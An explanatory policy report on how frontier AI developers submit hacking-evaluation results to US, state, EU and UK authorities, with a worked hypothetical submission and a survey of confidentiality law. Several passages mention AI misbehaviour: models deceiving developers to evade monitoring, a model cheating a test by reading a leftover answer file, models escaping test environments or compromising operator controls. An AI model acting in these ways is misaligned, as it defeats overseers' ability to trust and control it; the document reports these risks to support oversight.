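Starting in 2028, Illinois will require an independent auditor to assess each year whether a large developer has complied with the state's AI safety law. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit and send it to the state's emergency management agency, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the engrossed bill, the auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer published, so the auditor may know considerably more than officials do. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety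 audits of frontier AI models", which could lead an official to expect too much. The auditor checks whether the company followed the rules and its own procedures, and doesn't have to rerun the hacking test.

### When a hacking result falls under the state laws

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the model only has to give expert-level help, but for cyberattacks it has to act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A test showing that a model can run a destructive attack alone would therefore fall within the definition, but one showing that it makes human hackers much faster might not. A developer that reports a result of 12 out of 40 should say how much human help the model had.

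An evaluation can itself lead to an incident report. One type of "critical safety incident" occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The laws exclude evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour, so a developer may have to report a model that tricks its monitors during a hacking test, but not one that does so during a test of deception. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and the engrossed Illinois bill allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. If lives are in imminent danger, all three require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

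All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban isn't limited to state filings, so it appears to cover what a developer voluntarily tells CAISI or UK AISI. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

A developer can turn a voluntary submission into a duty, because the laws require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a company's framework promised to give CAISI its test results before every release, California's attorney general could seek a penalty for breaking the promise. Companies tend to word these commitments more loosely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind as promising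 only to "aim to share" information, and an attorney general would struggle to prove that the company had broken that commitment.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. It must also test the model with up-to-date methods, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The test results go into technical documentation that the AI Office can request.

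Most large developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign. A company outside the Code has the same duties under the act but must show in another way that it meets them.

Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk. It describes the model, the risks the company considered, the evaluations and safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also contain at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. For the hacking test, the office would receive some of the model's actual attempts as well as the score. Random selection prevents the developer from picking the five most flattering attempts, but five are still too few to show how often a model cheated or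 whether a broken task affected the total.

A company gives the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the EU market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the company is acting in good faith, it can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. It generally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

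The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including to source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can impose them for misleading answers. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

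These powers are much stronger than CAISI's, but they mostly apply later. The AI Office doesn't approve models before release. By the time an official reads the Model Report and suspects that the result of 12 out of 40 came from a poor scaffold, people across Europe may already be using the model.

### The United Kingdom

British law doesn't require developers to submit evaluation results to UK AISI. The memoranda of understanding the government signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are also voluntary. The company and the institute decide for each model what to share and when. UK AISI can tell the developer what it found and inform other parts of government, but it can't fine a company for an incomplete submission.

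The Labour government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not turned this into law. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his own bill in 2025 to create an AI authority and let accredited auditors inspect companies, but it did not become law either.

### One release in California, New York and the EU

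Suppose a large American developer plans to release a model on March 1, 2027. The company used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model, and its engineers began using the model internally in November 2026. The company has signed the Code of Practice and has an agreement with CAISI. The model solved 12 of the 40 tasks in its hacking test.

- **September 15, 2026:** The company settled its training plan on September 1, so it then knew that the model would pass the EU threshold. It has two weeks to notify the Commission.
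- **December 31, 2026:** The company files with California every calendar quarter. If it has assessed the catastrophic risk from its engineers' use of the model, it owes the Office of Emergency Services a summary, two months before the public can use the model.
- **January 1, 2027:** It must have registered with New York.
- **January 16:** The company plans to give the model to trusted partners on February 15. If it joins the federal framework and the model qualifies, the government's access can start now. CAISI may be testing the model at about the same time. Neither step is compulsory.
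- **March 1:** It publishes one transparency report, which can satisfy both California and New York. It gives the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim version with the full one to follow by March 22.
- **March 31:** It sends summaries of any new internal-use assessments to California and, for the first time, to New York.
- **September 1:** It owes the AI Office an updated Model Report if the model is still among its most capable.

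In practice, people in Illinois could use the model too, so the company would also have to register there and file summaries.

The company can prepare much of this from a single file on the hacking test, containing the model version, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts, item-level results and transcripts. The public report needs a short summary of the file, the Model Report needs a full account with samples, and CAISI can have as much as the company is willing to share. Working from one file also makes the company less likely to give two governments different figures.

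The internal-use summaries need separate evidence, because testing the finished product with its filters on provides little evidence about what could go wrong inside the company. Engineers there may be using an earlier version with fewer safeguards, and the model may have access to the company's own code and computers.

The company also can't rely on one risk assessment for both California and the EU. The Code of Practice treats help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks as a systemic risk, even when a person directs the attack. For its Model Report, the company would need to test how much the model helps human hackers, even if SB 53 leaves that risk out.

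A company may be unable to reuse results from American government tests. If the NSA tells the company how its model did on the classified benchmark, secrecy law may prevent the company from telling the AI Office. CAISI's findings may also be confidential, and the Code calls for outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A company that wants to use CAISI's work as evidence for the AI Office should get permission in advance. It should also record any changes to the model between January and March, because CAISI and the AI Office may be looking at different versions under the same name.

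The following table compares the channels as of December 2026.

| Channel | Who submits | What officials receive | When | What they may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, voluntarily | Access to models; the company's own results if it shares them | Before or after release | Test models, involve other agencies, suggest improvements; cannot block a release |
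| Scale AI | Any developer, voluntarily | Test results, if the developer chooses | No fixed time | Inform standards and policy |
| Executive Order 14409 | Any developer, voluntarily; access is for covered frontier models | Access to the model | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Run classified cyber tests and help choose partners; section 3 gives no licensing power |
| California SB 53 | Large developers must file summaries; all frontier developers must report incidents | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; incident reports | Every three months by default; incidents within 15 days | Pass on incident reports; the attorney general can seek penalties |
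| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California; large developers must also register | As in California, plus company details | Every three months by default; incidents within 72 hours | Pass on summaries and incident reports; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| Illinois SB 315, mostly from January 2027 | As in New York; large developers must also hire an auditor from 2028 | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | As in New York; audit report within 30 days of receipt | Pass on incident reports; the attorney general can seek penalties |
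| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk must comply with the act; Code signatories send Model Reports | Notification, Model Report, incident reports and anything the Commission validly requests | Notification within two weeks; Model Report by market release | Demand more information, evaluate the model, restrict or withdraw it, impose fines |
| UK AISI | Any developer, voluntarily | Whatever the two sides agree | Before or after release | Test models, advise the developer, inform government; cannot block a release |

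## Preparing a submission that an outside evaluator can understand

The company in the last example kept one file on its hacking test and used it to prepare its filings. The engineers who built the test can understand such a file without help because they remember what they wanted to find out and which runs went wrong. An official who opens it a month later has only the file and must guess at any missing details. Different kinds of missing details tend to lead to different wrong guesses.

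### The question and the model

A submission should start with the question the test was meant to answer, stated narrowly enough for a reader to see what it leaves out. "How good is the model at hacking?" is too broad. A better question is "Can the model, working alone, find and exploit flaws in deliberately vulnerable systems?", which leaves out attacks on defended networks, for example. CAISI says that many AI evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured. An official who isn't told what a test measured will probably assume the score answers their own question, which may be whether the model could break into a hospital's network.

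The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, gives guidance on automated tests in *Best Practice* (2026). It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run a test, and to acknowledge what the definition excludes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, also asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. A developer that does this only after seeing a score of 12 out of 40 can decide that 12 is reassuring, and might have decided the same about 18.

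The developer next identifies the exact version of the model it tested and the settings it used, including which safeguards were on and what standing instructions the model had, and describes what it has changed since. Without these details, an official will tend to assume that the developer tested the product it is about to sell, with the same safeguards.

### The tasks, the scoring and the effort

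The official needs to know how many tasks there were, what kinds, who wrote them, whether they were public and how the developer graded them. If the tasks were public, the model may have been trained on them, and the official could mistake memorized answers for skill.

A sample task can show what a test measures better than a paragraph of description. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that readers couldn't tell whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to plan. They suggest publishing an example question, with dangerous details removed if necessary.

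A test's scoring rules can hide progress between models. OpenAI's report on o3 included results from a multiple-choice virology test with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent, so a reader would conclude that o3 was no better. The test's makers later ran both models in a harder format that required picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI couldn't have followed the makers' recommended method, which came out after its report, but it could have warned readers with a note on the format and its limits.

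If another AI model did the grading, the submission should include that model's name and how often people checked its decisions. Capture-the-flag tasks mostly don't depend on a grader's judgment, since the tested model either finds the string or doesn't, but tests that give partial credit for promising steps do.

The developer should describe its elicitation in full, or an official may take 12 out of 40 as the most the model can do. The network advises evaluators who refine a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This record shows whether the score was still rising when the work stopped. If three rounds of improvements took the score from 6 to 9 to 12 and the team then ran out of time, a fourth might well have raised it again. If the last few rounds made no difference, 12 is more likely to be near the limit for that kind of scaffold.

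The history also matters when a developer compares two models. The network says that scoring should always stay the same across models, but prompts may have to differ if the aim is to get the best performance from each. A developer that spent a month tuning prompts for its new model and reused old prompts for the previous one should say so, because the official would otherwise attribute the whole difference in results to the models.

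### Baselines, individual results and uncertainty

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better, but not whether that was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the humans had taken the virology test in its harder format, but it still changes the impression from gradual improvement to roughly expert performance.

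A submission should describe any human baseline in detail, including how the developer recruited the participants and how their test differed from the model's. Otherwise, an official who reads that the model fell short of "experts" can't tell whether those experts were the best in the world or graduate students.

Item-level results should list every attempt at every task, with the kind of task, the outcome, the tokens used and the reason the run ended. An official who sees only the total score may assume that the model is equally good at every kind of task. The reason a run ended is easy to leave out, but it is very helpful because the score is zero whether the model gave up or ran out of tokens.

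The developer should also give a range around the score and explain how it calculated the range. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The model could be expected to score anywhere from 74 to 89 percent on a different set of similar questions. If another model scores 87, there may be no statistical reason to think it is better, but officials who see only the two scores will tend to rank it higher.

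### Faults and interests

Every large test has faults, and the people who ran it usually know most of them. The submission should list broken tasks, crashed runs, grading errors, suspected cheating and any runs the developer excluded, and say whether each one raises or lowers the score. Otherwise officials will accept the total score without allowing for these faults, and any who discover one later will begin to doubt the rest of the submission.

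The list should include anything the model did outside the bounds of the test. If a model got out of its test environment but failed the hacking task it was given, its score wouldn't show the escape, which an official would surely want to know about. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers cases in which an AI agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls during training or evaluation. Its ten voluntary practices include keeping the evidence and notifying the government.

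Last, the submission should say who ran the test and what they stood to gain. ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the model's developer. If the developer ran the test itself, the submission should say whom the evaluation team reports to and whether it can delay a launch, because both affect the pressure the team is under. If a contractor ran the test, the submission should say who chose and paid the contractor. Otherwise, the official may treat the results as independent confirmation.

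### How the published schemes compare

STREAM is the most exact of the published schemes. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, baselines, and interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum version and a full one, so two readers can grade the same report and compare their grades. Under the interpretation criteria, a developer should report how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement over what the results meant. Officials would learn a lot from either, but few companies would disclose them voluntarily.

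STREAM applies only to question-and-answer benchmarks in chemistry and biology, although its makers think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. It also has little on who ran the test and why, which is the main concern of *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025). After surveying 25 papers on evaluation, *Audit Cards* proposes that reports cover six things: the auditors' identity, what they evaluated, how they did it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process (how the auditors got the job and who paid them), and outside review. A report should also justify its choices and state its assumptions and limitations. *Audit Cards* refers readers to other guides for the technical details of particular kinds of test.

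ISED covers both sides more briefly. Its minimum contents are the purpose of the test, the method, the model's specifications, the limits on interpretation (including uncertainty) and conflicts of interest. It is the only one of these schemes designed for different readers. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive details that the public can't, and developers may need a full account of the weaknesses testers found.

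The American scheme is a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which takes technical staff through choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it draws on CAISI's experience of testing models with American companies. CAISI also has a template for evaluation reports. ISED expects such templates to spread but warns that they have to stay flexible. A hacking test that runs automatically fits the draft well. A study of how much the model helps human hackers doesn't, and for that a developer can turn to a separate draft that NIST put out for comment in November, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's new term for advanced AI.)

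The schemes are mostly designed for published reports, so a confidential submission may need more detail than they list. For example, neither STREAM's checklist nor ISED's minimum includes the result of every attempt at every task. A company might hesitate to publish those results, but it has much less reason to keep them from a government evaluator. Where publishing a detail would help attackers, STREAM suggests that the company show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the public report. This only works if the government receives more detail than the public report contains.

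A developer preparing to submit hacking evaluation results could reasonably use STREAM as its checklist and add the questions about access, payment and review from Audit Cards. Following only NIST's draft would be easier to defend to CAISI, but CAISI may still revise the draft, so following it is a weak reason to leave out something the official needs.

### What existing reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025, on nine components. A report got 2 for covering a component fully, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for omitting it. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30), what the test covered (1.25) and how it worked (1.15), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and the integrity of the process (0.15). Seventeen of the 20 reports had nothing on integrity.

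Twelve reports gave some account of the auditors' expertise, but only three described their background. Eighteen discussed limitations, though often too generally for readers to connect them to a particular choice in the test. Twelve stated at least one assumption. Practice also varied within companies, with average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

Government evaluators did no better on integrity. All three reports from AI safety institutes in the sample scored zero on it, and one also scored zero on access. Officials who want this information from developers should probably start including it in their own reports. The grades measure only what a report disclosed, so a badly run test could score full marks if its authors described it candidly.

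Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from the spring of 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, and they invited each company to dispute the grades. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one report, and eight of those were fully met in at least one. No single test met as many. OpenAI's best-described test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19.

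No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of what would prove the company's conclusions wrong. The lack of a full account of elicitation is the most serious of these gaps for an official, who needs one to judge whether a low score is reassuring.

The three reports predate STREAM, and companies have released many models since, so the counts don't describe current practice. The counts also cover only public documents, and the same companies may have told governments more. But much of the missing information would have taken little work to supply. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave error ranges but left out the human scores, while the other two companies gave the human scores but left out error ranges.

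### Three levels of access and information

A developer also has to decide how much to provide beyond the written account. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options into three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time.

At Access Level 1, evaluators can question the model and read its answers and written reasoning, but can't look inside it. They also get versions from different stages of training and a version that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, and they can turn the filters on and off. They receive only assertions about the company's own tests. For example, OpenAI once confirmed to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for minor updates and models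 that pose little systemic risk.

An official with this access could rerun the 40 hacking tasks and read the model's reasoning to tell refusals from real failures. But if the government's score differed from the company's, the official would have little information to explain the difference.

Access Level 2 adds a detailed description of the company's testing methods and the settings the model runs with. Evaluators can also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Extra training can reveal an ability that ordinary prompts miss, so it helps test whether the score of 12 out of 40 reflects weak elicitation. The probabilities allow more precise estimates from fewer runs. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level when a new model is significantly more capable than the last, and think companies can clearly provide it today.

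At Access Level 3, evaluators can inspect and alter the model's internal workings. They also receive the company's full internal test reports and transcripts, the design of its scaffold and its analysis of how well its safeguards work. An official could then go through the 12 successes one by one and check whether each was legitimate. The paper reserves this level for models with a sudden jump in ability, cases where the decision to release depends on the results, and cases where privacy-protecting technology makes such access safe. As of January 2026, outside evaluators hadn't tried access this deep on any closed commercial model.

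All three levels allow at least 20 business days, and the third allows more. The 20-day figure comes from the EU's Code of Practice, but actual evaluations have been much shorter. UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An official who has four days to read a long file will get little use from it.

The levels suit an evaluator who plans to run new tests. They work less well for an official trying to understand a test that the company has already run, because the transcripts arrive only at the third level, together with access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues say that companies can choose different levels for different kinds of access, and that a company worried about its secrets might offer more of one kind and less of another. For the hacking test, the sensible combination would often be first-level access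 to the model with third-level records of the test. Transcripts carry risks, including commercial ones, but letting officials read how a model attacked a practice server exposes much less than letting them examine its internals.

### Transcripts, a walk-through and someone to ask

A written account will leave out habits that its authors no longer notice, such as restarting a run when the connection drops. Officials can't ask about these habits if they haven't heard of them.

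Sample transcripts are the simplest remedy, if the official chooses them. If a model cheated in 5 percent of its runs, there is about a 77 percent chance that the EU's minimum of five random samples would include no cheating. With 60 samples, that chance falls to about 5 percent. If the model succeeded in only a few runs, the developer should send all of those transcripts and let the official pick a sample of the failures from the item-level list.

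In a live walk-through, an engineer runs a task while officials watch and ask questions. An hour of this can clear up details that would take weeks of letters, such as what the model sees when a command fails. The officials should choose the tasks, ideally one that the model solved and one that it failed. A single run may turn out differently from the recorded ones, so the session is useful for understanding how the test works but is poor evidence of how well the model performs.

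Someone also has to answer follow-up questions. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison, as companies in other industries appoint for outside assessments, partly to reduce the work for other staff. The liaison needs to be able to reach the engineers who ran the test. A contact in the policy department who can only forward emails will delay the answers, which may also become vaguer as people relay them.

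The developer and the evaluator should keep a shared log of questions and answers that records the dates, who answered, and any resulting changes to the submission. Officials in other agencies may read the file without having been on the calls, and they will miss any spoken correction that nobody wrote down. The log also protects the developer if someone later accuses it of hiding a fault it had already explained.

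### The hacking test on one page

The company that plans to release its model on March 1, 2027, could send CAISI the following page in late January. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model, working alone, find and exploit flaws in deliberately vulnerable systems? The test does not cover defended networks or help for human hackers. On January 4, before testing, the company set 20 solved tasks out of 40 as the trigger for a larger exercise. |
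| Model and settings | Candidate version of January 8, without refusal training and with filters off. The company has since added refusal training to the release version. With all safeguards on, that version solved 3 of 39 working tasks; nobody tried to get around the safeguards. |
| Tasks and scoring | 40 private capture-the-flag tasks: 12 web, 8 cryptography, 10 reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code) and 10 multi-step network attacks. A task counts as solved if any of five attempts finds the flag. Sample task attached. |
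| Elicitation | Command-line scaffold, no internet, 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The team tuned prompts on 15 separate practice tasks until scores stopped rising. On nine unsolved tasks, the model was still working when its tokens ran out. Given 25 million, it solved four of them: two reverse engineering, two network. |
| Baselines | Paid professional testers, two per task, four hours each, with internet: 30 of 39. The company's previous model, same settings: 5 of 39. |
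| Item-level results | Web 7 of 12, cryptography 3 of 8, reverse engineering 2 of 10, network 0 of 10. The model solved five tasks on every attempt, four on two attempts and three on one, so 36 of 200 runs succeeded. Full list attached. |
| Known faults | One network task never started. On one web task, the only successful attempt read a leftover answer file. Leaving out the first and counting the second as a failure gives 11 of 39. No excluded runs. |
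| Uncertainty | 11 of 39 is 28 percent. The 95 percent range for similar tasks is 17 to 44 percent. |
| Who ran it | The company's cyber team, which reports to the head of safety. Two members wrote both the scaffold and ten of the tasks. No outside review. The company has already announced the release date. |
| Records and contact | Transcripts of all successful runs and of any 40 failed runs that CAISI picks; walk-through on February 2; a named engineer; a shared question log. |

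The official can now see that 12 out of 40 slightly overstates the model's score under the company's small token budget and understates what the model can do. The correct score under that budget is 11 of 39. Adding the four tasks that the model solved with more tokens brings it to 15 of 39, or 38 percent. That could still be an underestimate, but extra tokens alone would probably add less on the other unsolved tasks, because the model stopped before reaching the limit on them.

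The breakdown matters even more. The model originally failed all ten multi-step network attack tasks, the kind that most resembles a real intrusion. But one task was broken, and the model solved two of the other nine when given ten times as many tokens. An official who saw only the original result might have concluded that the model couldn't carry out such attacks.

The model solved more than twice as many of the 39 tasks as its predecessor did with the same settings, though with so few tasks, chance could account for part of the gap. Professionals still did much better, but they had internet access and the model didn't, so the official should treat that comparison as rough.

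The result the company would most like to see quoted, 3 out of 39 with safeguards on, supports the least. It shows only how the product responds to someone who asks plainly and accepts a refusal. The company didn't try to get around the safeguards, as a determined attacker would.

Fifteen is still below the company's trigger of 20, but the company didn't say what budget it assumed when it set that trigger. Whether either number marks a real danger depends on assumptions that aren't defended on the page. In the meantime, the official can use the question log to ask the company to rerun every unsolved task with 25 million tokens, repair the broken one, and send the results before March 1.

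## Protecting commercial information without making the results unreadable

The company's one-page account of its hacking test contains little that a rival could use, but the files behind it are more sensitive because they contain the scaffold's code, the tuned prompts and transcripts of 200 attempts to break into computers. If the company sends everything, a leak could do serious harm, but if it blacks out whatever worries its lawyers, the official may again have little more than a score. The best way to protect a detail depends on why it is secret.

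### Five reasons for secrecy

A trade secret, such as how the company trained its model, is valuable as long as rivals don't know it. Officials usually need to know only how the training method affected the score, and the company can often explain that without revealing the method.

Other confidential commercial information includes an unreleased model's scores, its release date and the names of early customers. Much of this stops being sensitive on a known date. The company could ask for secrecy until March 1, when its model goes on sale, which an agency can promise more easily than permanent secrecy.

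Some details would help an attacker, such as the steps of a successful break-in or a prompt that defeats the safeguards. Releasing them could endanger the public, so they need protection even if the company is willing to publish them. The public can have a high-level description instead, as ISED suggests.

Test questions lose their value once they get into a model's training data. Withholding a few isn't enough, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar questions for training. ISED therefore thinks evaluators must withhold a large share of a test to reduce this risk substantially, though they still debate how much. A government also has to keep its private questions from the developer whose model it is testing.

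The government's own rules control access to classified material, such as the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models. Readers need a security clearance and an approved place to read it, and neither the company nor a helpful official can waive those requirements.

A single transcript can contain a working attack, a private test question and trade secrets about the scaffold, so the company should classify each item in its submission separately. If it treats the whole file as one secret, the strictest rule will apply to everything, including the harmless parts that officials need most.

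### Public requests under American law

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, including CAISI. Its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and any privileged or confidential commercial or financial information they obtained from a person.

According to the Department of Justice's guide to the act, the federal appeals court in Washington limits the first category to secret plans, formulas, processes and devices that a company uses to make its products. In 2001, that court held that an airbag's features and performance weren't trade secrets, because they described the finished product and not how the manufacturer made it. By the same reasoning, the company's training method could be a trade secret, but its model's score of 12 out of 40 probably couldn't.

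To qualify under the second category, the score would first have to be commercial. The closest precedent comes from nuclear power, where an industry institute gave the nuclear regulator reports on plant safety. The courts treated the reports as commercial because disclosure could affect the fortunes of the institute's member utilities. Hacking results that could influence customers or investors look commercial for a similar reason.

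However, another court ruled that damage to a company's reputation doesn't make information commercial. Trial courts have also disagreed over records of how companies run their compliance programmes. One treated them as commercial in 2018, but another refused to treat Volkswagen's that way in 2021. In July 2025, a federal appeals court held that contractors' reports on the make-up of their workforces weren't commercial, according to McGlinchey's *9th Circuit*. A developer that wants its safety results kept secret should be ready to explain what a competitor would gain from them.

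For Exemption 4 to apply, the agency must also have obtained the information from someone outside the federal government. In 1969, a court held that hearing aid test data didn't come from the manufacturers, because the Veterans Administration had run the tests with its own staff and equipment. CAISI's own tests of a company's model could fall outside the exemption for the same reason. But in 2004, an appeals court extended the exemption to government inspectors' observations of a company's raisins. The exemption is more likely to cover CAISI's summaries of figures that a developer sent.

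Finally, the information must be confidential. The Supreme Court interpreted that word in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department how much each store had taken in food stamps. Lower courts had ordered the release because the government couldn't show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

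The Supreme Court didn't decide whether an assurance of confidentiality is necessary. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* tells agencies to consider it anyway, and says a long history of protecting similar records can count as an implied assurance. If the agency said nothing about confidentiality, the Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide* still treats information that the company keeps private as confidential. The claim will usually fail if the agency indicated that it would publish the information. Before submitting anything, the company should get a written assurance and check CAISI's public notices. It also shouldn't quote the same score in a sales presentation.

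A confidential record may still have to be released if nobody can explain what harm would follow. In *Seife v. FDA, et al* (Justia, 2022), a federal appeals court treated only harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests as relevant. A trial court in California had earlier held that the loss of privacy was enough. A company that briefly records why each item is sensitive will be better prepared when an agency asks for its views before a release.

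### Limits on what American officials may disclose or use

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold a record, but the penalties for improper disclosure come from the Trade Secrets Act. The Act covers a firm's processes, operations and "style of work" as well as its trade secrets. According to PolicyRisk's *Disclosure of Confidential Information Generally*, a federal employee who discloses such information without legal authority can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must lose their job.

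The act, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, applies mainly to federal officers and employees, with a few specific additions. It doesn't apply to ordinary contractors or foreign partners, so the developer needs separate agreements that bind them. The act also allows disclosures that other laws authorise, and it doesn't stop officials from using what they read to make policy. Courts in Washington used to treat the act as covering at least everything in Exemption 4. Since *Argus Leader* broadened the exemption, it is unclear whether that is still true.

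The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection but covers much less information. It covers "defensive measures" against cyber threats and "cyber threat indicators", which the U.S. Code (2020) defines to include security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating security controls. If the model found an unknown flaw in widely used software during a test, the company's report of the flaw could qualify, but the score of 12 out of 40 would not.

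Under the act, sharing a threat indicator doesn't waive trade secret protection, and agencies must withhold it from the public. They may use it only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity or preventing serious harm. They can't use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, although it may inform regulations aimed specifically at cyber threats. The act generally channels electronic reports through the Department of Homeland Security, so a company that emails CAISI about a flaw shouldn't assume that these protections apply.

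The act may also lapse soon. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that it expires on December 11, 2026. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. The example company plans to make its submission in late January 2027, so it should first check whether the act is still in force.

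### The European Union, Britain and California

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission and other authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The article doesn't stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. Where necessary, they may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it, so a Model Report could reach regulators its author didn't expect to read it.

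Critics think the article favours companies. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that regulators face a high and undefined standard of strict necessity, while a company can often obstruct access just by asserting that something is a trade secret. The vagueness is a problem because an official who doesn't yet know why a score is low may struggle to prove that a particular transcript is necessary. However, the article limits what authorities may request and doesn't let a company refuse a necessary request because the answer is secret. Mishcon de Reya reproduces a stricter rule that requires national regulators to try other checks before seeking source code. That rule applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category from the general-purpose models that the AI Office supervises.

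In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to UK AISI because it is part of a government department. Section 41 exempts information that the department obtained from someone else if the supplier could sue for breach of confidence over its release. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but only when the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A company's own results, supplied in confidence, fit section 41 well. UK AISI's own test scores are harder to describe as information obtained from the company, so protecting them is more likely to depend on section 43 and its public interest test.

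California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they must publish to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted original for five years. The confidential summaries of internal-use assessments are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff who need to know. This exemption covers specific reports, so a developer that also volunteers item-level results may have to rely on the state's general exemptions to protect them.

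### Practical controls and what they cost the reader

These laws mostly apply after someone requests or discloses a record. Day-to-day protection comes from arrangements the developer and evaluator make beforehand, and nearly all of these make the results harder to understand.

Written terms should state what officials may use the submission for, which agencies and contractors may see it, and how the agency will handle a public records request. If the terms are too strict, officials lose context. For example, they would lose a useful baseline if they couldn't compare the results with other companies', and a ban on showing the results to anyone outside CAISI could exclude the intelligence analyst who knows whether the 40 tasks resemble real attacks.

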